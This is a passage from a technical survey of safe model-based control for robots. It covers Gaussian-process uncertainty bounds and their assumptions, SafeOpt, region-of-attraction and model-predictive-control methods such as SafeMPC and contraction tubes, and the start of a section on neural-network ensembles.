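The GP's standard deviation describes functions drawn at random from the distribution that the designer assumed. A robot has one fixed set of dynamics, and safety depends on the error for that one function. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound of this kind for algorithms that search for the maximum of an unknown function. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise,

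$$|\mu_n(z) - f(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and all } n.$$

This is the guarantee that a set of plausible models needs. It holds even when the agent chooses each new input in light of earlier results, as a learning agent does. For a general assumed noise level, the multiplier is

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_w}\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)}.$$

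$B$ limits the size and roughness of the starting guess's error, in a sense that depends on the kernel. Without noise, the model's error at $z$ would be at most $B\sigma_n(z)$. The real noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The failure probability $\delta$ enters through a logarithm, so making it smaller widens the bound only slightly.

The remaining term, $\gamma_n$, is the maximum information gain, the most that $n$ observations could reveal about the function:

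$$\gamma_n = \max_{z_1,\dots,z_n} \tfrac12 \ln\det\left(I + \sigma_w^{-2}K\right).$$

With $\sigma_w^2 = 0.01$ and $k(z,z) = 1$, a single observation gives 2.31 units of information. Repeating it at the same input adds only 0.34, while an observation far away adds another 2.31. Under a flexible kernel, distant inputs are nearly unrelated, so $\gamma_n$ is large and the error bound must be wider.

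Published versions of the formula use different noise factors. Chowdhury and Gopalan multiply the square root by $R$ alone, but they also fix the assumed noise variance just above 1, whereas most implementations use an estimate of the real noise variance. To adapt the theorem to these implementations, we can divide the kernel by $\sigma_w^2$ and set the assumed noise variance to 1. The prediction stays the same, the standard deviation becomes $\sigma_n/\sigma_w$, and the norm limit becomes $\sigma_w B$. Applying the theorem and converting back gives the factor $R/\sigma_w$, which equals 1 when the assumed noise level is correct.

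*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) and *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) both use this factor. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) sets the assumed variance to the real one but keeps the factor $R$, which makes the noise part of $\beta$ ten times too small when the noise level is 0.1.

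### How wide the bound is

The algorithm by Vignola and colleagues uses the correct noise level, so its factor is 1. It also replaces $1/\delta$ with $d_x/\delta$ so that the bound covers all $d_x$ state coordinates together. For $B = 1$, $\gamma_n = 10$, four state coordinates and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$\beta = 1 + \sqrt{2\,(10 + 1 + \ln 80)} \approx 6.55.$$

Tightening $\delta$ to 0.001 raises this only to 7.2, but increasing $\gamma_n$ to 40 raises it to 10.5.

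Practitioners commonly use a multiplier of 2. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, but only for one coordinate at one input. The theorem's multiplier is more than three times as large because the theorem covers every coordinate, input and time. In four dimensions, the theorem's box of possible next states has about 115 times the volume of the box from a multiplier of 2.

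Suppose a model predicts that the car will stop 0.5 metres short of a wall, with $\sigma = 0.2$ metres. If $\beta = 2$, the car can brake as planned. If $\beta = 6.55$, the plausible stopping points extend 0.8 metres past the wall, and the plan becomes acceptable only once $\sigma$ falls below 0.076 metres.

### What the norm limit assumes

Every kernel defines a set of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The basic members are weighted sums of kernel bumps, and the space also includes the limits of such sums. For $g(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(z,z_i)$, the norm is

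$$\|g\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)}.$$

The theorem assumes that the error of the starting guess, $g = f - \mu_0$, lies in this space and has a norm of at most $B$. If $k(z,z) = 1$, this implies two simple limits:

$$|g(z)| \le B, \qquad |g(z) - g(z')| \le B\sqrt{2 - 2k(z,z')}.$$

With a squared exponential kernel, the square root is at most the distance between the inputs, measured in length-scales. $B = 1$ therefore requires the starting guess to be wrong by at most 1 unit anywhere, and its error to change by at most 1 unit per length-scale. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because every extra bump in the error adds to the norm. An error made of ten well-separated bumps of height 0.5 meets both conditions but has a norm of about 1.6.

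Data can show that a proposed $B$ is too small but not that it is large enough. If a function fits the observations, adding a nonzero function from the same space that is zero at every recorded input leaves the fit unchanged, and scaling up the added function makes the norm as large as one likes. The norm of the fitted prediction is also a poor guide to $B$. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that this norm underestimates the norm of the true function.

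Knowledge of the machine might help set the norm bound $B$, but nobody has found a reliable way to convert that knowledge into a number. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm. For many kernels, it acts like an energy that penalises rapid variation. This helps intuition, but an engineer rarely knows enough about the unknown part of the dynamics to calculate the norm. Dubied and colleagues also describe a rigorous and reasonably tight $B$ as hard to obtain. They suggest estimating a lower limit from data and adding a margin, so safety depends on the margin being large enough.

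### Testing the guarantee

Because of this difficulty, most implementations do not calculate $\beta$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and the popular family of safe learning algorithms based on it replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. SafeOpt tunes a controller by trying only settings whose predicted performance, minus $\beta\sigma$, meets a safety threshold. It applies the error bound to an unknown function from controller settings to performance, while model-based methods apply the same bound to dynamics.

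The 2024 paper measured what the shortcut costs. It drew 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and generated 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the band $\mu \pm 2\sigma$ failed to contain the whole function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with very large differences between functions. The authors then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

| Choice of $\beta$ | Runs with a safety violation |
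|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with $B = 2.5$ | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm, 10 | 0 |

The formula used $\delta = 0.01$, which allows about 100 unsafe runs. Understating $B$ by a factor of four produced more than thirteen times that number. The rates are for a single function, but one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee meant to hold for every function in the space. The result with the correct norm shows that the theorem works when its assumptions hold.

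The kernel can also be wrong. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, tested the effect of a wrong length-scale on 50 functions, with 10,000 data sets for each. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the GP used 0.2, the bound contained the function every time. When they swapped the two values, so that the GP assumed a smoother function than the real one, 6 of the 50 functions violated the 99% bound in more than 1% of their data sets, and 13 violated the 99.99% bound in more than 0.01%.

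If the assumed length-scale is too short, the function stays in the space but its norm can increase, so their statement that the bound needs no change is slightly too strong. For example, a broad bump of height 1 has a norm of 1 under its own kernel. Under a much narrower kernel, matching its height at $m$ well-separated points already requires a norm of about $\sqrt{m}$, so $B$ has to grow too. The experiments had enough slack to absorb the increase, but it can be much larger with many input dimensions.

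Software usually chooses the length-scale by picking the value that makes the recorded data most probable. The theorem, however, assumes a kernel fixed in advance, and the 2021 paper leaves the fitted case as an open problem. This matters particularly for a cautious agent, because its early data come from gentle manoeuvres, in which the dynamics look smooth, so fitting will tend to favour a long length-scale. Erring in that direction is dangerous, and it also lowers $\sigma$ in places the agent has not visited.

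Contact breaks the assumption. When a foot is about to strike the ground, its next velocity can jump as a function of its current state. The second limit above then cannot hold for any finite $B$, because its right-hand side shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach each other. A starting guess that contains the jump in exactly the right place would remove the problem, but a small error in the jump's position would bring the problem back.

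Kernels such as the squared exponential are universal, meaning that functions in their space can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is a common defence, and Capone and colleagues mention such kernels as the usual choice when little is known about the system, but universality does not limit the norm $B$. If a soft contact changes the velocity by 0.5 units within 0.001 length-scales, $B$ must be at least 500. Even where $\sigma$ is only 0.01, the bound then allows an error of 5 units, which is ten times the change in velocity.

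### Tighter bounds

Some of the width in the standard formula is avoidable. The information gain $\gamma_n$ allows for the most informative data that the agent could have collected, but once the data are in, the agent knows which inputs it visited. The 2021 paper therefore uses the determinant of the actual kernel matrix. With the noise factor from the 2024 paper, and for an assumed noise variance of at most 1, the multiplier becomes

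$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_w}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \sigma_w^{-2}K\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}.$$

This gives a much smaller value for an agent that has mostly repeated the same few manoeuvres. In the 2021 experiments, with 50 observations, $\beta$ ranged from about 4.2 at $\delta = 0.1$ to 5.0 at $\delta = 0.0001$. The formula printed in that paper has the factor $R$ alone, so the corrected values would be higher wherever the assumed noise variance was below 1.

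*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) replaces the form $\beta\sigma$ with upper and lower limits on the function, calculated by optimisation, given a cap on the noise and a cap $B$ on the norm. In one test with data on a grid, the average gap between the limits was 20, against 1,090 for the GP bound. Doubling $B$ increased the gap only to 24, while the GP bound roughly doubled. Users can therefore choose a generous $B$, but the method still requires a value for it and a hard limit on the noise.

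Allowing for a wrong kernel has widened the bound much more. The 2021 paper gives a version of the GP bound that remains valid if the assumed kernel differs from the true one by a known amount. In the length-scale test where the ordinary bound had failed, this version contained every function, but its average width was about 95. The example function plotted in the paper has a norm of 2, so its values must already lie between -2 and 2, and a bound that wide adds no information.

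Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, also avoid scaling the standard deviation. Their global bounds apply to the expected extreme values over unseen data, a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds at every input with high probability.

### Estimating the norm, or doing without it

Tokmak and colleagues estimate $B$ from data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the observations, calculates their norms, and sets $B$ near the top of that range. The estimate is large enough with a chosen probability, assuming the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same source. They tested this on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, using settings that allowed an underestimate in about 10% of cases, and found two underestimates.

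The method depends mostly on this assumption. The test functions were themselves random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions that the algorithm generates, and real dynamics are not produced this way. The authors acknowledge that they have in effect imposed a prior on the unknown function. Even so, their method works better than guessing the bound $B$ on the function's norm. For a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with $B = 1$ and was too cautious to find the best setting with $B = 25$. The new algorithm found the best setting without making unsafe choices. It also tuned a balancing controller on a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

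Their algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions. Performance often changes most sharply near unsafe settings, for example where a controller goes from barely stable to unstable. A single $B$ for the whole space has to be large enough to cover those changes, which makes the agent overcautious in the smooth regions where it operates.

Fiedler and colleagues instead remove the norm from the safety test. Their 2024 algorithm treats an untried setting $x'$ as safe if a tested setting $x$ satisfies

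$$y - E - L\,\|x - x'\| \ge h,$$

where $y$ is the measured performance at $x$, $E$ is a limit on the noise, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant and $h$ is the safety threshold. If the measurement is 3.0 and the threshold 2.0, with $E = 0.2$ and $L = 2$, every setting within 0.4 of the tested one is safe. The GP only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel or a small $\beta$ can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

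An engineer can often derive $L$, a limit on a rate of change, from physics, but an RKHS norm has no such direct meaning. $L$ must still be correct, though, and it may be very large near a contact. Because a single $L$ must also cover the steepest part of the whole space, the certified steps can be very short. An agent that already has a safe fallback and some spare data can instead adjust $\beta$ on held-out transitions, although this does not give a guarantee at every input.

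### Data and dimension

Exact GPs become slow as data accumulate. Wang and Zhang (2024) explain in *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* that preparing a model from $n$ transitions takes operations proportional to $n^3$, and storing it takes memory proportional to $n^2$. The kernel matrix for a thousand transitions needs only 8 megabytes, but an hour of driving at 60 Hz produces 216,000 transitions, whose matrix would fill about 370 gigabytes. Each new variance prediction also takes about $n^2$ operations, and a planner may need thousands of these predictions before it can act.

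Sparse GPs summarise the data with $m$ representative points, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and reduce the computation for a variance prediction to about $m^2$ operations. They do not automatically keep the guarantee, but according to the 2021 paper, the bound remains valid without changes if the method uses only a subset of the data and leaves the kernel fixed. Other approximations need a known limit on the error they introduce, and the agent must add that limit to the bound.

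The agent also needs more data to keep $\sigma$ small when there are more input dimensions. Covering a region two length-scales wide with points one length-scale apart takes $3^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. That is 243 for four state variables and one action, and about $3 \times 10^{21}$ for 45 inputs. Real trajectories occupy only a small part of such a space, so an agent that stays close to them can use far fewer points.

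The information gain $\gamma_n$ loosens the bound further. Chowdhury and Gopalan cite a growth rate of $n^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for the Matérn kernel, whose parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness. At an input that the agent revisits $n$ times, $\sigma$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while $\beta$ grows as $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$. With $\nu = 2.5$, halving the bound takes about 7 times as much data in one input dimension and about 16,000 times as much in five. These are worst-case rates, and the determinant formula avoids much of the growth when the data are repetitive.

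Engineers can keep the dimension low by giving the GP less to learn. Wang and Zhang describe models that keep the known physics and use a GP only for the remaining error, often in a few state variables. In Dubied and colleagues' quadrotor simulation, the GP learns the hard-to-model aerodynamic effect of flying close to the ground. This approach works when the unknown part is smooth and depends on few inputs. However, a planner still has to carry the uncertainty forward over several steps, and after the first step the GP's input is uncertain too.

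Vignola and colleagues used GPs for a simulated pendulum and a cart that swings up a pole, where their theory applies. For a real race car with 45-dimensional observations, they switched to ensembles of neural networks, which the GP theorem does not cover.

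## Safe sets and model predictive control with Gaussian processes

The GP error bound limits how far the next state can be from its prediction, but this isn't enough to keep the agent safe. An agent can satisfy every constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating one later, like the braking car that was already too close to the wall to stop. The agent has to avoid such states as well as the forbidden ones.

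One way to keep an agent safe is to find a region that the system never leaves under a given policy. If the region contains no forbidden states, an agent that starts inside it and follows that policy stays safe indefinitely. Another way is to plan a route back to a small region of this kind before every action. Both approaches constrain every state instead of limiting an expected total cost.

### Regions the system cannot leave

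In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues look for such regions in tasks where the agent must bring a system to a goal state and hold it there. They use a Lyapunov function $v(s)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good choice. If every step from a state with $v(s) \le c$ lowers $v$, these states form a region of attraction, which means that a system that starts in the region cannot leave it and eventually reaches the goal.

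The agent does not know the true dynamics $f$, so it cannot check this directly. But if $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, the GP bound limits its next value:

$$v(f(s,a)) \;\le\; v(\mu_n(s,a)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma_n(s,a).$$

If the right-hand side is below $v(s)$ throughout the region, then $v$ falls under every plausible model, including the true one.

No computer can test infinitely many states, so the method tests a grid in which every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, each grid point must pass a stricter test:

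$$v(\mu_n(s,a)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma_n(s,a) \;<\; v(s) - L_{\Delta}\tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Take a grid point with $v(s) = 1$ and a predicted next value of 0.8, and let all three Lipschitz constants be 1, $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = 0.01$. The right-hand side is 0.97. With $\sigma = 0.05$ the left-hand side is 0.9 and the point passes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ it is 1.0 and the point fails, although the prediction is the same.

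The algorithm enlarges the region by collecting data. It chooses the policy and the value of $c$ that give the largest certified region, measures the dynamics at an informative state and action inside it, refits the GP and repeats. In an illustrative run, the region reached its largest possible extent after 30 measurements. On a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that must balance upright, the method improved a neural-network policy without the rod falling.

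The grid restricts the method to systems with few state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1, a grid with $\tau = 0.01$ has 40,000 points for two variables and about 26 billion for four. The test also cannot succeed very near the goal, where $v(s)$ is smaller than the margin $L_\Delta\tau$, so that region needs a separate argument.

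The agent also has to reach the states it selects for measurement. A simulator can reset the system to those states, but a real machine has to move there from its current state. The proof that the region keeps growing relies on assumptions about which states the system can reach. The method also requires a suitable Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is stable near the goal. An engineer can often design that policy from an approximate physical model, since most such models are accurate close to the operating point.

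### Planning a way back

Model predictive control (MPC) checks one planned trajectory at a time, whereas certifying a region requires checking all of it. The agent plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first and then plans again. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses MPC in an algorithm called SafeMPC, which takes an action only if it has a plan for returning to safety afterwards.

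The first step of a plan is easy. The agent knows its current state, so the GP bound puts the next state in a box around the prediction. At the second step, the agent has to predict from every state in that box at once. SafeMPC therefore represents the possible states as an ellipsoid with centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$,

$$E(p,Q) = \{s : (s-p)^\top Q^{-1}(s-p) \le 1\}.$$

It approximates the known part of the dynamics by a linear function around the centre, with slope matrix $A$. A linear function maps an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid, here with centre $\mu_n(p,a)$ and shape $AQA^\top$. The true next state can differ from a state in this new ellipsoid by at most

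$$\beta\,\sigma_n(p,a) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla}\, r^2 + L_g\, r$$

in each coordinate, where $r$ is the largest distance from the centre to the edge of the old ellipsoid. The first term is the GP's error at the centre. The second covers the curvature of the known model, whose slope changes by at most $L_\nabla$ per unit of distance. The third allows the unknown part of the dynamics, with Lipschitz constant $L_g$, to differ away from the centre.

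These errors form a box, and the sum of a box and an ellipsoid is not an ellipsoid. So SafeMPC encloses the box in an ellipsoid and then encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third, which adds states that the system cannot reach. The ellipsoid around the box has 1.6 times the box's area in two dimensions and 17 times its volume in six.

Repeating the calculation gives an ellipsoid for every step of the plan, and these can grow quickly. Consider a single state variable that changes by the chosen action plus an unknown amount, with $\beta\sigma = 0.02$ everywhere and $L_g = 0.2$. If the agent fixes its actions in advance, each step multiplies the radius by 1.2 and adds 0.02. In reality the agent will observe each state and can correct deviations. Suppose it plans to undo 30% of any deviation from the centre at each step:

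| Steps ahead | Radius with fixed actions | Radius with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.19 |

With feedback, the radius never exceeds 0.22. SafeMPC includes this kind of feedback. The designer chooses the feedback strengths beforehand because optimising them along with the plan was slow and numerically unstable.

The whole ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints. For a constraint of the form $w^\top s \le b$, such as a wall or a speed limit, this requires

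$$w^\top p + \sqrt{w^\top Q\, w} \;\le\; b.$$

The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends from its centre towards the limit. If a wall is at 3.0 metres and the ellipsoid extends 0.14 metres towards it, the plan must keep the centre at or below 2.86 metres.

Finally, the last ellipsoid must lie inside a terminal safe set, where a known fallback policy can keep the system safe from then on. For a car, this set could contain the states where it drives slowly near the middle of its lane, and the fallback policy could be a simple controller that holds it there. The terminal set can be small, because planning extends the agent's range beyond it.

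### Always having a plan

A safe planner should be recursively feasible, meaning that if a safe plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next. The standard proof constructs the next plan by removing the action just executed from the old plan and adding one action from the fallback policy at the end.

This argument does not quite work for SafeMPC. The fallback policy keeps the real system safe, but the ellipsoid after the extra step also contains states that the system cannot reach, and some of these may lie outside the terminal set. The optimiser would then reject a safe plan.

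Koller and colleagues solve the problem by keeping the last successful plan in reserve. If the optimiser finds no new plan, the agent executes the next action of the old one. If the optimiser keeps failing, the agent finishes the old plan, which ends in the terminal set, and switches to the fallback policy. An agent that starts in the terminal set has a plan in reserve from the beginning. The reserve plan also covers cases where a safe plan exists but the optimiser misses it.

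Safety then follows if every ellipsoid contains the true state, which the GP bound ensures with probability at least $1-\delta$ jointly over all steps and plans. The agent therefore stays safe with that probability, however long it runs. Many MPC methods instead require each step to be safe with a fixed probability, such as 99%, which allows an average of ten unsafe steps per thousand.

### Errors that repeat from step to step

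Most GP-based planners use an approximation that needs less computation. In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) describe the future state by a normal distribution and carry its mean and covariance forward through the plan. The output of a GP is generally not normally distributed, even if the input is. Moment matching calculates the output's mean and variance and continues with a normal distribution that has both. A cruder method evaluates the GP only at the mean of the input, which can give poor predictions over long horizons.

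The planner then keeps the mean away from each constraint by a margin, usually some multiple of the predicted standard deviation. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated car that crosses hilly terrain under a speed limit. The car broke the limit when the planner used no margin. A margin of two standard deviations prevented this but made the car perform the task less well. Adding data from a stretch of terrain the model had not covered recovered some of the performance without causing violations.

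Hewing and colleagues state that they give up strict guarantees for speed. Their distributions are approximations, and their constraints apply to each step separately. It is also dangerous for the planner to treat the model's errors at successive steps as independent. That assumption is reasonable for random noise, which is drawn anew at every step, but the model's errors come from ignorance of a single fixed function. A model that overestimates the grip of the tyres at one moment will probably do so again a tenth of a second later.

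Suppose that each of 25 steps adds a position error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The total error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and 25 centimetres if the same error repeats at every step. If a planner assumes independence and leaves a margin of 10 centimetres, the calculated probability of exceeding the margin is 2.3%, but the true probability is 34% if the error repeats. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues avoid this problem because they allow for the largest error in the worst direction at every step.

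Sampling keeps the errors consistent without assuming the worst. The planner draws several complete functions from the GP, simulates the same plan under each, and accepts the plan only if all the simulated trajectories are safe. Since each trajectory uses one function throughout, its errors repeat as real model errors do. The protection this gives depends on the number of samples. If a plan is unsafe under 5% of the functions, it has a 36% chance of passing 20 samples, and it takes 59 samples to bring this below 5%. The real chance of accepting such a plan is higher, because the optimiser adjusts the plan until it is safe under the sampled functions. The method also assumes that the real dynamics resemble a random draw from the GP, which the error bound does not require. Computing time grows with the number of functions, although the simulations can run in parallel.

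### Experiments with SafeMPC

In 2018 Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to hold it up beyond a certain angle. The agent's only task was to learn about the dynamics. In one experiment, the simulator could place the pendulum in any state before each of 300 measurements, provided the agent had a plan for returning to the safe set. With one-step plans, the agent could go only one step outside the safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans gave the most information. With five-step plans, the last ellipsoid was so large at first that the agent explored less. The ranking was similar when the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets.

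A safe route of four steps is too short for most tasks. SafeMPC therefore plans a second trajectory for performance, which can be longer and may use an approximation of the uncertainty that takes less computation. Both trajectories must begin with the same action, so the agent takes the best action from which it can still return to safety.

Planning the two trajectories together can work better than choosing the best action first and then replacing it with the nearest safe one. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. An agent at position 0 can stay or move one place left or right. Position −1 gives the highest reward but is forbidden, and position 1 gives half as much. The best action without constraints is to go left, and the nearest safe action is to stay, so an agent that replaces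 its action afterwards stays at 0 forever and receives no reward, while one that plans both trajectories together goes right.

The 2019 paper also compared SafeMPC with cautious MPC on a reinforcement learning task. A simulated cart had to carry a balancing pole to a point 0.4 metres from the end of its rail without dropping the pole or running off the end. Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes. The baseline used approximate chance constraints in the style of Hewing and colleagues, while SafeMPC used a safe plan of two steps:

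| Length of performance plan | Failures, cautious MPC | Failures, SafeMPC | Final task cost, cautious MPC | Final task cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The task cost measures distance from the goal and is averaged over successful episodes only. SafeMPC avoided all failures with the longest plan, though its task cost was about 7% higher. With shorter plans it was safe but slow to reach the goal, and without a performance plan it found no reasonable strategy.

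This comparison does not isolate the effect of the ellipsoids, because the baseline also lacked a terminal set and a reserve plan. Koller and colleagues attribute its failures with long plans to the optimiser finding no solution and the agent having nothing to fall back on. A cautious planner with a reserve plan might have done much better. The sample is also small, since no failures in 48 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

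The experiments were also more favourable than a real application. They used $\beta = 2$ instead of the theorem's value, a shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues found to be unsafe. They also derived the pendulum's terminal set from its true region of attraction and the cart's fallback policy from its true dynamics, neither of which an agent on a new machine would know. Koller and colleagues expected that a carefully optimised version could run in real time, but they did not measure run times.

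### Tubes that stay narrow

The pendulum results suggest that growing ellipsoids limit how far SafeMPC can plan. Dubied and colleagues replace them with a tube whose width is a single number. Before operation begins, they construct a feedback controller together with a way of measuring distance, called a contraction metric. Under this controller, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a rate of at least $\rho$ when both experience the same disturbances. The tube contains all states within a distance $\delta_t$ of the planned state $z_t$, and its width follows

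$$\dot\delta_t = -(\rho - L_G)\,\delta_t + G_M\,\beta\,\sigma(z_t) + E_M.$$

The constant $L_G$ limits how much the unknown part of the dynamics can push trajectories apart. $G_M$ converts the GP's error bound into the new measure of distance, and $E_M$ accounts for outside disturbances such as wind. If $\rho$ is larger than $L_G$, old uncertainty fades while new uncertainty enters, so the tube settles at a finite width. For example, if $\rho - L_G = 1$ per second, the GP term is 0.10 and the wind term is 0.02, that width is 0.12, however long the plan is. The planner also has less to compute, because the tube requires only one number per step, while an ellipsoid's shape requires 21 for a system with six state variables.

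The method requires finding a contraction metric beforehand by solving a set of matrix inequalities, which may have no solution for some systems.

The method is also recursively feasible, even if the GP learns during operation. This is difficult to guarantee because new data shift the GP's prediction as well as narrowing its error band. Suppose the old GP puts an unknown force between 0.1 and 0.5, and the updated one puts it between 0.3 and 0.6. The new band is narrower but includes values above 0.5, so a plan that was safe only for forces up to 0.5 may no longer pass the safety check.

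Dubied and colleagues keep both GPs and use the range where their bands overlap, from 0.3 to 0.5. They let the optimiser plan with any weighted combination of the GPs' predictions. The optimiser can always keep the old prediction of 0.3, for which the largest possible error is still 0.2, so the old plan remains valid. It can also move to 0.4, which reduces the largest possible error to 0.1.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly over a hill while the GP learned how the nearby ground affected its lift. Each plan covered 7.5 seconds in 50 steps. The ellipsoids from the 2018 version of SafeMPC grew so fast that the calculation broke down after about one second, while the new tube remained finite. Learning during the flight brought the quadrotor to its terminal set 6% sooner and reduced the tracking cost by 9%, compared with a version that used only the 52 data points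 collected beforehand. The paper does not report the number of constraint violations for either version.

Preparing the controller took 5.5 minutes on a laptop. During the flight, one iteration of the optimiser took 51 milliseconds with the fixed GP and 89 with the learning one, and evaluating the GPs took nearly 90% of that time. The controller was supposed to act every 150 milliseconds, so only one or two iterations would fit between actions, although the optimiser was allowed up to 50. The experiment also took the limits on the slope of the unknown force from the true force, which would not be available on a real quadrotor, and simply set $\beta$ to 3.

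The four ways of predicting uncertainty compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Conservatism | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions (Hewing and colleagues) | Approximate, for each step separately | Low, sometimes too low | An action every 20 ms on miniature race cars |
| Sampled functions | Depends on the number of samples and on the GP prior | Lower than for worst-case sets | Grows with the number of samples |
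| Ellipsoids (Koller and colleagues) | All steps together, with a plan in reserve | High for long plans | Not measured |
| Contraction tube (Dubied and colleagues) | All times together, with recursive feasibility | Much lower than for ellipsoids on the quadrotor | 51 to 89 ms per iteration |

### How far the methods have reached practice

Berkenkamp, Koller and Dubied and their colleagues offer the strongest guarantees but tested their methods only in simulation. Hewing and colleagues ran the most demanding hardware tests, driving real miniature race cars. They reported better performance and safety than with a controller that ignored the learned model, but gave no strict guarantee. They reached 20 milliseconds by using a sparse GP and choosing its representative points to suit the current plan. Dubied and colleagues note that GP-based MPC has worked on several kinds of robot, but mostly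 without theoretical guarantees that the constraints hold.

Schoellig and colleagues explain part of this gap in their October 2026 review. Reliable error regions are often hard to obtain, and those that exist tend to be too conservative for practical use. Terminal sets are also hard to construct, so engineers often settle for sampling, backup controllers or soft constraints. Soft constraints allow a violation, at a penalty, when the optimiser can find no other solution. Even Dubied and colleagues used them in their simulation, to keep the optimiser's intermediate calculations solvable.

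The review lists applications of learning-based control in autonomous racing, quadrotors, power electronics, industrial processes and the gradual reduction of medication. These applications use many kinds of learning and control, so they are weak evidence about GP-based MPC in particular. The review's open problems include how to keep learning during operation, within real-time limits on computing and memory, while preserving the guarantees.

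## How neural-network models estimate their own uncertainty

Gaussian processes work best on smooth systems with few inputs, and many robots have neither property. A neural network can represent sudden changes, and its prediction time does not grow with the amount of training data. But an ordinary network outputs a prediction without an uncertainty estimate like $\sigma$, and it overfits when data are scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) addressed both problems with a probabilistic ensemble, a group of networks that each predict a distribution over next states. Such ensembles are now the usual dynamics model for robots that measure their own joint positions and speeds.

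### Probabilistic ensembles

For each state coordinate, network $e$ outputs a mean $\mu_e(s,a)$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2(s,a)$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \left[\frac{(s'_n-\mu_e(s_n,a_n))^2}{\sigma_e^2(s_n,a_n)} + \ln \sigma_e^2(s_n,a_n)\right]$$

over the recorded transitions, where $s'_n$ is the observed next state. The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance, and the second penalises a large variance. The sum is smallest when the variance equals the average squared error at similar inputs. If the outcome of an action varies by about 0.1 metres for reasons the inputs don't explain, the network learns a standard deviation of about 0.1. The variance therefore stands for aleatoric uncertainty.

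Epistemic uncertainty requires several networks, trained from different random starting weights. Chua and colleagues also gave each network its own data set, drawn with replacement from the recorded transitions, so that each one missed about 37% of them. Near the data, the networks have to fit much the same transitions and make similar predictions. Far from the data nothing holds them together, and they tend to extrapolate differently. For $M$ networks, the combined prediction and the two uncertainties are

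$$\mu = \frac1M\sum_e \mu_e, \qquad \sigma_{\text{al}}^2 = \frac1M\sum_e \sigma_e^2, \qquad \sigma_{\text{ep}}^2 = \frac1M\sum_e (\mu_e-\mu)^2.$$

Suppose three networks predict how far short of a wall a braking car will stop:

| Network | Mean (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

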